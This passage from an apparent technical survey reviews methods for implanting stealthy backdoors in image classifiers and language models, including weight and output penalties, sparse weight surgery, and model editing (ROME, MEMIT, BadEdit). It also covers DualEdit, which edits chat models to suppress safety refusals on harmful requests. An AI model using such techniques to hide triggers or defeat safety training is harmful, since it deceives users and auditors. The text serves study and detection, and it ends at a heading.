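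Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the False Trade-off*, used EWC to backdoor the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. They attacked two versions of the generator that had already been fine-tuned, one for anime and one for photorealism. With a fixed penalty strength, the ASR was zero on both. These failed attacks also had the best scores on clean prompts, so a good clean score is of little use without the ASR for the same model.

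Lu and colleagues then adjusted the penalty during training, raising λ when the clean loss was high relative to the backdoor loss and lowering it when the encoder was not learning the backdoor. This raised the attack success rate to 100%. On clean anime prompts, the cosine similarity between the backdoored and clean encoders' outputs was 0.954, compared with 0.957 for the failed attack and 0.214 with no protection.

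It is not clear how much of this comes from EWC. Lu and colleagues compute their Fisher values from the gradient of one minus the cosine similarity between the clean encoder and an identical copy. That quantity is at its minimum when the two are identical, so its gradient is zero and the penalty as printed would do nothing. Their code may differ, since they report that raising λ suppresses the trigger. But in tests on the unadapted encoder with one type of trigger, changing the clean loss from squared error to cosine similarity raised similarity to the clean encoder from 0.818 to 0.973. Then making the penalty adaptive left it almost unchanged, at 0.972.

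For language models, two methods restrict the direction of a weight change instead of penalising its size. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines harmless edits, such as updating facts, to directions in which the loss on general capabilities has low curvature. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) applies a related restriction to backdoors. Its null-space constraint allows only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of internal signals.

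### Neural network surgery

Another approach is to change very few weights, but let each of them change by any amount. In *Neural Network Surgery*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of doing this, including an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute changes. After each training step, the penalty pulls every weight back towards its original value by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, a weight that has moved by 0.004 returns exactly to its original value, while one that has moved by 0.05 keeps 0.04 of the change.

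Their most successful method starts by training all the weights. At intervals, it resets the weights that have changed least to their original values and freezes them, until only a chosen number can still change. They used it on BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. On the SST-2 dataset, changing only 1,000 weights gave an ASR of 99.55%. The correlation of correctness with the clean model was 0.920, compared with 0.511 when they trained every weight on the same poisoned data.

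They also tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 93.87%:

| Weights changed | Clean accuracy | ASR | Correlation of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 million | 92.72% | 98.56% | 0.572 |
| 500 | 94.01% | 98.25% | 0.819 |
| 100 | 93.65% | 97.97% | 0.829 |
| 10 | 92.76% | 96.87% | 0.736 |
| 3 | 91.47% | 95.51% | 0.683 |
| 2 | 86.38% | 86.02% | 0.489 |
| 1 | 92.88% | 10.50% | 0.761 |

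Changing fewer weights helped until only about 100 were being changed. Below that, each one had to contribute too much, so the backdoor worked less well and normal behaviour got worse.

The choice of weights mattered as much as their number. On the longer IMDB reviews, training a random 100,000 of BERT's weights produced an ASR of 55.84% and cut clean accuracy from 93.59% to 65.68%. The successful method needed to change only 1,000 weights. More than half of those were in the trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent that word. Because the trigger was a rare word, changing its embedding had no effect on most reviews. In the image classifier, the three changed weights all fed a single channel that responded to the trigger.

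Changing fewer weights did not always improve consistency. On SST-2, training with the L1 penalty changed 22 million weights and gave a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.920 for changing 1,000 weights, but its attack success rate was lower, at 92.34%.

### Small changes that do a lot of damage

A very small edit can damage clean accuracy and still produce a weak backdoor. When Zhang, Ren and colleagues made the L1 penalty strong enough that only one weight changed in a CIFAR-10 model, clean accuracy fell from 93.87% to 75.14%, and the attack success rate was only 27.35%.

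Some language models are even more fragile. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag studied individual weights on which a whole model depends in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). Setting these "super weights" to zero in OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.3 billion weights, multiplied its perplexity by 3,663. Its accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 60.65% to 27.0%, barely above chance. In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a multiple-choice test would understate the damage.

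They also trained small sets of OLMo-1B's weights on the science questions and froze the rest. Training the 100 largest weights reduced accuracy to 25.3%, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the layers where super weights occur raised it to 64.18%. Changing fewer weights can therefore do far more harm, although these were not backdoor experiments. In five other models, however, setting the largest weights to zero had no measurable effect. An auditor who knows only how many weights changed, or how far they moved, still has to run the model to find out how its behaviour changed.

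## Penalties that tie outputs to the clean model

An attacker who has the clean model can penalise changes in its outputs directly, instead of keeping the weights close and expecting the outputs to stay similar. During training, the attacker runs the clean and backdoored models on the same clean inputs and adds a penalty to the loss wherever their outputs differ. The weights can then change as much as necessary to implant the backdoor, as long as the outputs on those inputs stay nearly the same.

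### The anchoring loss

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed the anchoring loss, which penalises changes in the logits. For one clean input it is

anchoring loss = Σ εᵢ²

where εᵢ is the backdoored model's logit for output i minus the clean model's. This is the same sum as the logit distance, so it is 1 for the earlier stop sign. The attacker averages it over the available clean inputs and minimises

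total loss = [1/(1 + λ)] × (loss on clean and triggered inputs) + [λ/(1 + λ)] × (anchoring loss on clean inputs)

The two fractions add up to one. A penalty strength λ of 2 gives the anchoring loss two-thirds of the weight, and a λ of 0 gives an ordinary BadNets attack.

Unlike the ordinary loss on correct labels, the anchoring loss preserves the clean model's mistakes. If the clean model classifies a muddy stop sign as a warning sign, the anchoring loss falls when the backdoored model repeats the error, even though correcting it would lower the ordinary loss. An attacker who wants the two models to be indistinguishable would prefer the repeated error.

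### How the penalty limits KL divergence

The KL divergence between the clean probabilities p and the backdoored probabilities p* depends only on p and the logit changes:

KL(p‖p*) = ln(Σ pᵢ e^εᵢ) − Σ pᵢεᵢ

For small logit changes εᵢ, the KL divergence is approximately half their variance, weighted by the clean probabilities pᵢ: ½ Σ pᵢ(εᵢ − ε̄)², where ε̄ = Σ pᵢεᵢ. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the divergence is at most half the anchoring loss.

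Suppose the clean model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attack changes their logits by 0.2, 0 and −0.1. The probabilities become 0.746, 0.175 and 0.079, and the KL divergence is about 0.0058. The squared logit changes add up to 0.05, so the bound is 0.025, more than four times the true value. The bound is loose partly because ε̄ is 0.13, and adding the same amount to every logit does not affect the probabilities. Changing the logits of unlikely outputs also has little effect on the KL divergence, but the anchoring loss weights all logit changes equally.

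The KL divergence is also at most a quarter of the anchoring loss, for logit changes of any size. This is because the divergence equals half the variance of the logit changes under some set of probabilities between p and p*, and that variance is at most half the sum of the squared changes.

Some published figures appear to break this stricter bound. For the unpenalised attack on Tiny-ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.684 and an average logit distance of 0.678. These cannot both be right if the logit distance is the sum in their formula. They probably divided the sum by the number of classes, which would not affect comparisons between methods on one dataset. But it would mean that the summed logit change was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the published distance is smaller on CIFAR-100 (0.70) than on CIFAR-10 (1.39).

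Zhang and colleagues also show that, in a linear model, the average rise in clean loss approximately equals the same half-variance. Penalising logit changes should therefore help preserve average performance as well as agreement on each input. This argument applies when the changes are small and the clean model is at a minimum of its loss.

### Results on five datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested anchoring on three image datasets, using ResNet-34 and 640 clean images, and on two sets of film reviews, using BERT and 64 clean sentences. The trigger was a five-pixel pattern in the images and a rare word in the reviews. In these tables, "BadNets" means the same attack without the penalty.

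| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | Accuracy, BadNets | Accuracy, anchoring | ASR, BadNets | ASR, anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.72% | 93.58% | 94.41% | 97.63% | 97.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.79% | 75.90% | 78.30% | 96.30% | 94.10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.27% | 53.39% | 55.42% | 90.05% | 88.39% |
| IMDB | 93.59% | 78.91% | 84.85% | 99.96% | 99.88% |
| SST-2 | 92.32% | 87.61% | 88.53% | 99.77% | 99.66% |

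They also compared anchoring with three penalties on the weights: an L2 penalty, EWC and the L1 version of neural network surgery. The next table gives the KL divergence from the clean model.

| Dataset | BadNets | L2 | EWC | Surgery | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.273 | 0.235 | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.046 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.684 | 0.680 | 0.717 | 0.735 | 0.573 |
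| IMDB | 1.009 | 0.728 | 0.636 | 0.534 | 0.702 |
| SST-2 | 0.367 | 0.251 | 0.291 | 0.253 | 0.210 |

Anchoring worked best on the two CIFAR datasets, where it cut KL divergence by about 80% and brought clean accuracy within half a point of the clean model's. On CIFAR-10, the correlation of correctness rose from 0.697 to 0.859, which implies that about 145 of 10,000 test images changed between right and wrong, compared with about 340 without anchoring. Attack success rate fell by 0.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100.

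On Tiny-ImageNet, anchoring recovered only 2 of the 13 points of accuracy that the unpenalised attack had lost. There were only about three clean images for each of the 200 classes, so the penalty captured little of what the clean model had learned. The penalty also had little weight, since Zhang and colleagues chose λ separately for each dataset and set it here to one-fiftieth of its CIFAR-100 value.

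On IMDB, accuracy stayed almost 9 points below the clean model's, and the correlation of 0.470 implies that about 11% of reviews switched between correct and incorrect classification. Surgery had a lower KL divergence than anchoring, although anchoring had the smaller logit distance (1.540 compared with 2.237). A smaller logit distance lowers the upper bound on KL divergence, but not necessarily the divergence itself.

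Small differences in these tables are weak evidence, especially for the film reviews. When Zhang and colleagues ran the IMDB experiment five times, anchoring's accuracy averaged 89.38%, with a standard deviation of 2.33 points, compared with 84.85% in the main table. On SST-2, the unpenalised attack averaged 83.30% over five runs, compared with 87.61% in the main table. Anchoring beat the unpenalised attack by a statistically significant margin on all five datasets, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the weight penalties. Anchoring's 1.2-point accuracy lead over surgery on IMDB could easily be chance.

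### Why it helps to start from the clean model

Anchoring resembles distillation, but in Zhang and colleagues' terms it starts from the same clean model whose logits it preserves, whereas distillation copies a separate teacher. They varied the teacher and the starting point on CIFAR-10:

| Starting weights | Teacher | Clean data | Clean accuracy | ASR | KL | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
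| Clean model | Same clean model (anchoring) | 640 images | 94.41% | 97.28% | 0.014 | 0.859 |
| Clean model | Another clean ResNet-34 | 640 images | 94.52% | 97.14% | 0.055 | 0.742 |
| Clean model | Same clean model (anchoring) | Full set | 94.93% | 99.32% | 0.023 | 0.822 |
| Random | Clean model | Full set | 94.40% | 99.44% | 0.111 | 0.674 |

The second ResNet-34 was about as accurate as the original and slightly improved the backdoored model's accuracy. But it made different mistakes, so copying it pulled the backdoored model away from the original. Smaller and larger teachers gave similar results, with KL divergences of 0.056 and 0.059.

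Using the clean model as the teacher is also not enough if the network starts from random weights. The network then has to learn to agree with the clean model from examples, and can match it on the training images while differing on others. An exact copy already agrees with the clean model on every input, so training only has to preserve that agreement. From a random start, distillation even gave a higher KL divergence than an L2 penalty towards the clean weights (0.050) or EWC (0.055), because those penalties pulled the random weights towards the clean model.

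With the full dataset, the anchored model moved slightly further from the clean weights than the unpenalised one (2.23 compared with 2.11), but its KL divergence was less than half as large (0.023 compared with 0.051). An auditor who measured only weight distance would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Starting from the clean model, more than anchoring, also helped backdoored models evade one detector from 2020. The detector tests a model on images of random noise, because backdoored models tend to be overconfident about them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it easily caught a backdoored model trained from scratch but missed the ones fine-tuned from the clean model, with or without anchoring. A second detector, which searches for one small change that pushes many images into the target class, was less effective against the anchored model than against the unpenalised one.

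### Hidden layers and penalty strength

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 640 images, anchoring only the logits kept the model closer to the clean one than anchoring the earlier layers as well. Logit anchoring alone gave a KL divergence of 0.014. The broader penalty covered changes in seven sets of internal values, from the first layer to the logits. Averaging it over all the individual values gave 0.070, almost the same as no penalty. Averaging within each layer first, so that all seven sets counted equally, gave 0.037.

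The network has only ten logits but far more values in its early layers, so the logits have almost no influence on the first kind of average. Even with equal weighting, they make up only a seventh of the penalty. The rest penalises changes to internal values, which may be harmless because later layers can discard or cancel them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that restricting the hidden layers so strongly interferes with learning the backdoor, so the attacker has to choose a smaller λ, which protects the outputs less.

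For logit anchoring, raising λ brought clean behaviour closer to the clean model's but reduced the attack success rate once λ became too large. To see why, consider a toy model in which one shared weight controls both behaviours. Moving the weight by x changes one clean logit by x and changes the target label's lead on a triggered input from −3 to −3 + 5x. With two possible labels, the attacker minimises ln(1 + e^(3 − 5x)) + λx².

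| λ | Change in clean logit (x) | Anchoring loss (x²) | Target label's probability on triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 25% |

The backdoor works on this input only if the target label's probability is above 50%, which requires x to be above 0.6. It therefore fails once λ passes about 2.1. Other triggered inputs would fail at other values of λ, so as λ increases, the attack success rate over a whole test set would hold steady at first and then decline. The trade-off is milder in a real network, which has millions of weights, because training can often change them in ways that affect triggered inputs much more than clean ones.

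Zhang and colleagues recommend the λ that maximises the sum of clean accuracy and attack success rate, and they used the same sum to decide which training epoch to report. But the sum does not measure instance-wise consistency. On CIFAR-10, anchoring raised the sum by 0.48 points over the unpenalised attack and distillation from the other ResNet-34 raised it by 0.46, although distillation's KL divergence was four times as large as anchoring's. An attacker who cared most about agreement on each input might choose a larger λ and accept a lower attack success rate, so these results do not show the best agreement anchoring can achieve.

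### What the penalty measures, and on which inputs

A claim that an attack "used a KL penalty" or "matched the clean model's outputs" leaves a lot open. One open question is whether the penalty compares logits or probabilities, and another is the direction of any KL divergence. Suppose a clean model gives three outputs probabilities of 90%, 9.99% and 0.01%:

| Change on a clean input | Anchoring loss | KL(clean‖backdoored) | KL(backdoored‖clean) |
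|---|---|---|---|
| All three logits rise by 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The likeliest output's logit falls by 1 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.073 |
| The unlikeliest output's logit rises by 6 | 36 | 0.039 | 0.193 |

The anchoring loss penalises even the harmless first change, which limits the attacker's freedom somewhat. But it is also very sensitive to the last change, which raises an output's probability from 0.01% to 3.9%. If that output is the attacker's target, the backdoor has started to leak. KL(clean‖backdoored) is poor at detecting new behaviour. It is lower for this change than for the modest loss of confidence in the row above, so a low value is weak evidence against leakage.

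The choice of clean inputs matters at least as much. The anchoring bound applies to each input separately, so a small penalty on 640 photographs does not limit how much the outputs change on any other photograph. Similar inputs will often be protected too, because the same weights process them, but this has to be tested. If the attacker's clean set consists of English questions, the penalty does not directly restrict how the model writes code or answers in French. If the set contains no near-trigger inputs, the penalty can be close to zero even when the backdoor also activates on phrases resembling the trigger.

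For a language model, the evaluator also needs to know the source of the text on which the two models' predictions were compared. Suppose a backdoored model adds an advertisement to 1% of its ordinary answers. Text from the clean model would almost never contain the advertisement, so the comparison would show only that the backdoored model assigns a slightly higher probability to the advertisement's opening words at the point where it could have begun. Text from the backdoored model would sometimes contain the advertisement, and the clean model would assign it a very low probability.

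Some recent evidence suggests that penalising changes in a language model's outputs protects the model better than adding good examples to its training data. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to stop fine-tuning from making a model misaligned outside the task it was learning. Mixing in examples of aligned behaviour was insufficient, while a simple KL penalty on such examples worked better than more sophisticated methods. They still found a consistent trade-off between alignment and learning the new task. A backdoor attacker faces a similar problem in teaching one behaviour without disturbing the rest, though these experiments did not test backdoors.

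### Clean knowledge preservation in vision-language models

Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, tested a KL penalty with clean inputs from a dataset the model was not trained on. Their attacker has a trained model that describes images, but none of its training data. The attacker takes 3,000 image-caption pairs from a public dataset and makes a triggered copy of each by adding a small pixel pattern to the image and inserting a fixed sentence into the caption.

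Their penalty, called clean knowledge preservation, is KL(clean‖backdoored) on the 3,000 clean pairs. The full method also adds a loss that keeps triggered captions faithful to the image and, during training, gives more weight to clean or triggered examples, whichever the model is handling worse. The table shows the effect of each part on BLIP-2, a captioning model. The clean model scored 113.5 on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match ones written by people.

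| Training objective | Inserted sentence on clean images | Inserted sentence on triggered images (ASR) | CIDEr on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 |
| With clean knowledge preservation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 |
| With the loss on triggered captions | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 |
| With adjustable balance | 0.0% | 99.9% | 104.0 |
| With all three | 0.0% | 99.9% | 115.0 |

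On its own, clean knowledge preservation stopped the leakage by preventing the model from learning the backdoor. This attack looked excellent on clean inputs, like the failed attacks on Stable Diffusion. Adjusting the balance stopped the leakage without disabling the backdoor, but made clean captions worse. Combining all three parts avoided both problems. However, the table does not include results for the adjustable balance with only one of the other parts, so we cannot tell from it how much the KL penalty contributes to the full method.

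Caption quality stayed close to the clean model's on two other datasets, with CIDEr scores of 93.0 on Flickr30k (95.2 for the clean model) and 135.1 on COCO (134.7). However, another result suggests that the scores depend heavily on training details. A standard BadNets attack on the first dataset scored only 50.0 on clean images and did not leak, while the "ordinary loss" attack, which is very similar as described, scored 111.9 and leaked often.

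Clean behaviour was harder to preserve when the model answered questions about images. On the OK-VQA dataset, the full method lowered the clean score from 45.0 to 39.4, and the sentence still appeared in 2.1% of clean answers. On VQAv2, the score fell from 66.1 to 60.9. A simpler attack without the penalty, which blends the trigger into the whole image, scored slightly higher on OK-VQA, at 40.3, but the sentence appeared in 13.5% of clean answers. The penalty therefore did more to prevent leakage than to preserve correct answers. Lyu and colleagues did not fine-tune a clean model on the same unfamiliar data without adding the backdoor, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the change of dataset.

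Increasing the number of clean pairs from 1,000 to 3,000 raised the CIDEr score on clean images from 110.3 to 115.0, but with 5,000 pairs the score fell to 106.1. The number of triggered copies rose at the same time, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to them.

### KL penalties in language-model attacks

Recent attacks on language models use similar penalties, with mixed results. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, hid behaviour that appears after a user fine-tunes the model, so fine-tuning takes the place of a trigger in the input. To keep the released model looking normal, they penalised its KL divergence from a reference model on clean data. In one attack, Llama-3.2-1B inserted an advertisement in only 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. Its general abilities were less well protected:

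| Benchmark | Comparison model without the attack | Attacked model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 59.0 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 67.0 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 28.9 | 30.2 |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attacked model as close to the comparison model on most benchmarks, and their tables highlight any score that is at least 85% of the comparison model's. A fall from 59.0 to 51.6 meets that standard, but an auditor with the comparison model would easily notice it. The damage also varied with the hidden behaviour, and MMLU fell by only 0.6 points when the attack instead made the same model comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning.

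Their reference model was a modified version of the base model. Evaluators should ask which reference was used whenever someone reports a low KL divergence, because a backdoored model can match its reference closely while both differ from the model users believe they are getting.

Das and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another relative to a reference model. They used the clean model as the reference and trained for a preference for biased answers over the clean model's ordinary ones. When the preferred answers contained only the biased text, DPO had the lowest average MMLU score of the five attacks they compared, even though it is often described as including an implicit KL constraint. Scores improved when they attached the biased text to the ordinary answer instead.

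The DPO loss helps to explain why the constraint offered so little protection. It depends on how much the preferred answer's probability has grown relative to the rejected answer's:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities under the trained and reference models, σ is the function that converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the reference counts. If both answers become ten times less likely under the trained model, the loss does not change, even though the lost probability goes to other answers. The preference pairs were also about the topics that trigger the bias, so as Das and colleagues describe it, the loss did not compare the two models on clean inputs.

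Some attacks use narrower penalties or compare different outputs. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes an extra loss that discourages the attacker's target content on clean inputs. This loss addresses leakage but does not prevent other changes to the model's clean answers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests an attack with a KL penalty between one model's predictions with and without the trigger. The penalty is meant to hide the trigger's effect from a detector, and a low value is not evidence that the model still behaves like the clean one.

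A KL penalty does not reliably keep unwanted behaviour out of a model. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning in which several participants train a model together and one of them contributes malicious answers. Penalising divergence from the model's original behaviour barely reduced the attack's success at either strength tested, and it impaired learning when nobody was attacking.

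## Editing a small number of weights directly

An attacker can also skip training and calculate the change to the weights in one step. Researchers developed this technique, called model editing, to correct single facts in language models without retraining them. An attacker can use its formula to limit how much the change affects the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

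Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed rank-one model editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In one example, they edit a model so that its output places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Each layer of a language model contains a small network with two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The first matrix helps turn a token and its context into a list of numbers, the key k. Multiplying the key by W gives another list, the value Wk, which later layers use to predict the next word.

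To change a fact, the editor finds the key k\* that the subject's name produces, searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes W so that k\* retrieves v\*. Many matrices would do this. ROME chooses the one that changes the values of ordinary keys least, measured by total squared error:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the (uncentred) covariance of ordinary keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. It is large in directions that ordinary keys use heavily, so multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the edit away from them. In a backdoor, k\* is the trigger's key. Any other key k receives a share of the trigger's change equal to

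(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Suppose keys have two components and C = diag(1, 0.01), so the first component of an ordinary key is typically much larger than the second. The trigger's key k\* is (1, 1), so C⁻¹k\* is (1, 100) and the denominator is 101.

| Key | Share of the change with C | Share without C |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, (1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary key, (1, 0) | 1% | 50% |
| Unusual key, (0, 1) | 99% | 50% |

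The weighting almost eliminates the effect on the ordinary key but nearly doubles it on the unusual one. This reduces the average effect, since few inputs have keys like (0, 1). But the average is over the text used to estimate C. If that text is Wikipedia, the edit may do more harm to inputs that are rare there, such as computer code.

C is also the curvature of the squared error, up to a constant. ROME therefore takes the same kind of curvature-aware step that limits damage in fine-tuning, and the calculation is exact for the one layer it edits. The formula does not control how later layers respond to the small changes that remain in that layer's output.

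Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many keys at once. Their method, MEMIT, minimises the errors on old and new keys together, so the new keys need not retrieve exactly the values the editor wants:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys, R is the gap between their target and current values, and C is now an average over ordinary keys. λ works like a penalty strength. In the two-component example, raising λ from 1 to 100 reduces the change from 99% to 50% of the intended amount for the trigger, and from 1% to 0.5% for the ordinary key.

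The small side effects of individual edits can add up. In the MEMIT paper's experiments, making 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J one after another reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% to 0.9%. Adding the same facts in bulk with MEMIT left accuracy at 26.6%.

### BadEdit

In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) turned model editing into a backdoor attack. A trigger can appear in any sentence, and its key varies with the surrounding words, so they took a key from each of several triggered examples and used the formula for many keys. They then calculated a second update from the same examples without the trigger, using the correct answers as targets, and added it to the first.

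The attacker needs only 15 examples, each with a triggered copy, and the matrix C, for which Li and colleagues used published statistics from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They edited one matrix in each of three neighbouring layers, which is about 2% of the weights in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and 3% in GPT-J (6 billion). The edit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL and just over six on GPT-J.

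Without examples in the prompt, the attack success rate was between 96% and 100% on four tasks, and the backdoor mostly survived fine-tuning on clean data. The next table shows the effect of a backdoor for sentiment classification on two unrelated tasks, answering factual questions (ZSRE) and conversational questions about a passage (CoQA).

| Attack | Examples | ZSRE, GPT-2 XL | CoQA, GPT-2 XL | ZSRE, GPT-J | CoQA, GPT-J |
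|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 34.10% | 44.50% | 38.88% | 55.60% |
| BadEdit | 15 | 34.09% | 44.30% | 38.57% | 55.50% |
| BadNets fine-tuning | 15 | 28.82% | 33.40% | 24.84% | 37.50% |
| Logit anchoring | 15 | 30.37% | 34.63% | 25.16% | 36.73% |
| Logit anchoring | 67,349 | 28.86% | 33.40% | 27.07% | 44.10% |

Anchoring did poorly even with the full sentiment dataset, probably because it penalised changes only on sentiment examples. BadEdit used a covariance computed from general text, which restricted the edit more broadly.

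These are only average scores. GPT-2 XL's clean accuracy on sentiment stayed at exactly 57.80% after the edit, but this is weak evidence because guessing would score about 50%, so the model had little accuracy to lose. The result with a few worked examples in the prompt is more informative, since accuracy was 86.12% before the edit and 86.08% after.

Li and colleagues came closest to an input-by-input comparison when they asked each model for its opinion on many topics before and after the edit. The sentiment changed on 0.63% of topics for GPT-2 XL and 1.88% for GPT-J. The effects were sometimes larger on newer models. For example, Falcon-7B lost 3.17% of its clean accuracy on a task about people's native languages.

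### Why an edited model falls back into refusal

Attackers who want a chat model to comply with harmful requests often choose v\* so that the answer begins with a word such as "Sure". Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *DualEdit* that the model may still go on to refuse, which they call safety fallback. The edit makes the opening words more likely but leaves the model's safety training in place, and refusal words became more likely again roughly 10 to 27 tokens into the answer.

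Their method, DualEdit, looks for a value that makes agreement more likely and refusal less likely:

loss = −Σ ln P(agreeing words) + λ Σ ln P(refusing words)

The two sums can start at very different sizes. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.001 before the edit and "sorry" has 0.5, the absolute values of their logarithms are 6.9 and 0.69. With λ at 1, the refusal term would start at a tenth the size of the agreement term. DualEdit measures this ratio on the unedited model and sets λ in proportion to it, so λ would be 10 times a chosen constant. (The printed formula makes λ negative, which would reward refusal, so the code presumably uses the absolute value.) If λ is too large, the loss can keep falling as refusals become rarer, even if the model never gives the attacker's answer.

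There are also many ways to agree or refuse, and targeting all of them can pull the value in conflicting directions. DualEdit groups them into a few clusters and targets representative words. On one set of harmful requests, removing both the balancing and the clustering lowered the attack success rate from 81.5% to 68.4% and raised the fallback rate from 22.7% to 41.8%.

Jiang and colleagues state that DualEdit had the highest attack success rate on every model and dataset, but their table shows that MEMIT did better on one set of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, with 61.3% against DualEdit's 59.1%. Their fallback rate is also hard to interpret. They meant it to count answers that begin by agreeing and then refuse, but it was between 75% and 96% for the three main models before any edit, so it probably includes plain refusals.

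Side effects were larger on the newer models. Across seven benchmarks, the average score rose from 60.6% to 61.0% for Llama-2-7B, but fell from 81.6% to 79.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.5% to 81.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The reported average loss of 1.48% covers all three models. Qwen's accuracy on the harder science questions fell by 7.1 percentage points.

The edited models also behaved differently on harmful requests without the trigger. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33.6% of the requests in one set before the edit and 20.5% after. This 13-point fall is a change in clean behaviour, though it would count as a good result in a test that looked only for leakage. The four other editing methods produced similar falls, so the cause may be editing in general or a difference in how the unedited model was tested.

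*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* retested some of these methods alongside its own, SteerEdit. One of its benchmarks, AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge prefers the model's open-ended answers to a reference model's.

| Model and edit | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, clean | 33.2 | 52.2 | 74.6 |
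| ROME | 25.0 | 49.3 | 65.6 |
| DualEdit | 29.3 | 52.1 | 73.8 |
| SteerEdit | 32.1 | 52.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, clean | 32.6 | 62.4 | 84.8 |
| ROME | 32.2 | 62.3 | 80.1 |
| DualEdit | 19.8 | 62.6 | 82.8 |
| SteerEdit | 31.0 | 62.2 | 82.0 |

DualEdit cut Qwen's AlpacaEval score by more than a third but barely affected its scores on the other two benchmarks. An evaluator who used only questions with short, fixed answers would have missed most of the damage.

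SteerEdit replaces the covariance weighting with its stricter null-space constraint, applied to keys recorded from a set of clean prompts. When the trigger was absent, Llama-3-8B complied with 2.3% of harmful requests with the constraint and 63.7% without it. Removing the constraint also lowered the model's average score on the three benchmarks from 98.6% to 61.2% of the clean model's. However, the recorded keys come only from the last token of each prompt, so the constraint does not directly protect keys at earlier positions.

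### Keeping the backdoor in a separate part of the network

Earlier attacks on image classifiers tried to keep the backdoor in a separate component. TrojanNet, which Tang and colleagues published in 2020, adds a tiny network that recognises the trigger, and combines that network's output with the original classifier's. The original weights don't change, and neither do the outputs on clean images as long as the added network doesn't activate. But the attack changes the architecture, so a user who specified the architecture, as in BadNets, could notice the addition.

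In 2021, Qi and colleagues kept a classifier's architecture but replaced a narrow subnetwork, sometimes only one channel wide, with one trained to detect the trigger. They cut the new subnetwork's connections to the rest of the network, except for its link to the target class. All other weights stay the same, but the model loses whatever the old subnetwork did, so clean accuracy depends on how much the old one contributed to classification.

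Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped individual bits in the stored weights, which an attacker might do by disturbing a computer's memory while the model is running. They flipped 84 bits out of 88 million in a CIFAR-10 classifier, which then assigned 92% of test images containing the trigger to the target class. An attack in memory leaves the model file unchanged, so checking the file would not reveal it. The attack may still change clean behaviour, because flipping one important bit can greatly alter a weight.

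More recent attacks on language models also make very sparse changes, but without a separate network to contain the backdoor.

### The Phi-2 study

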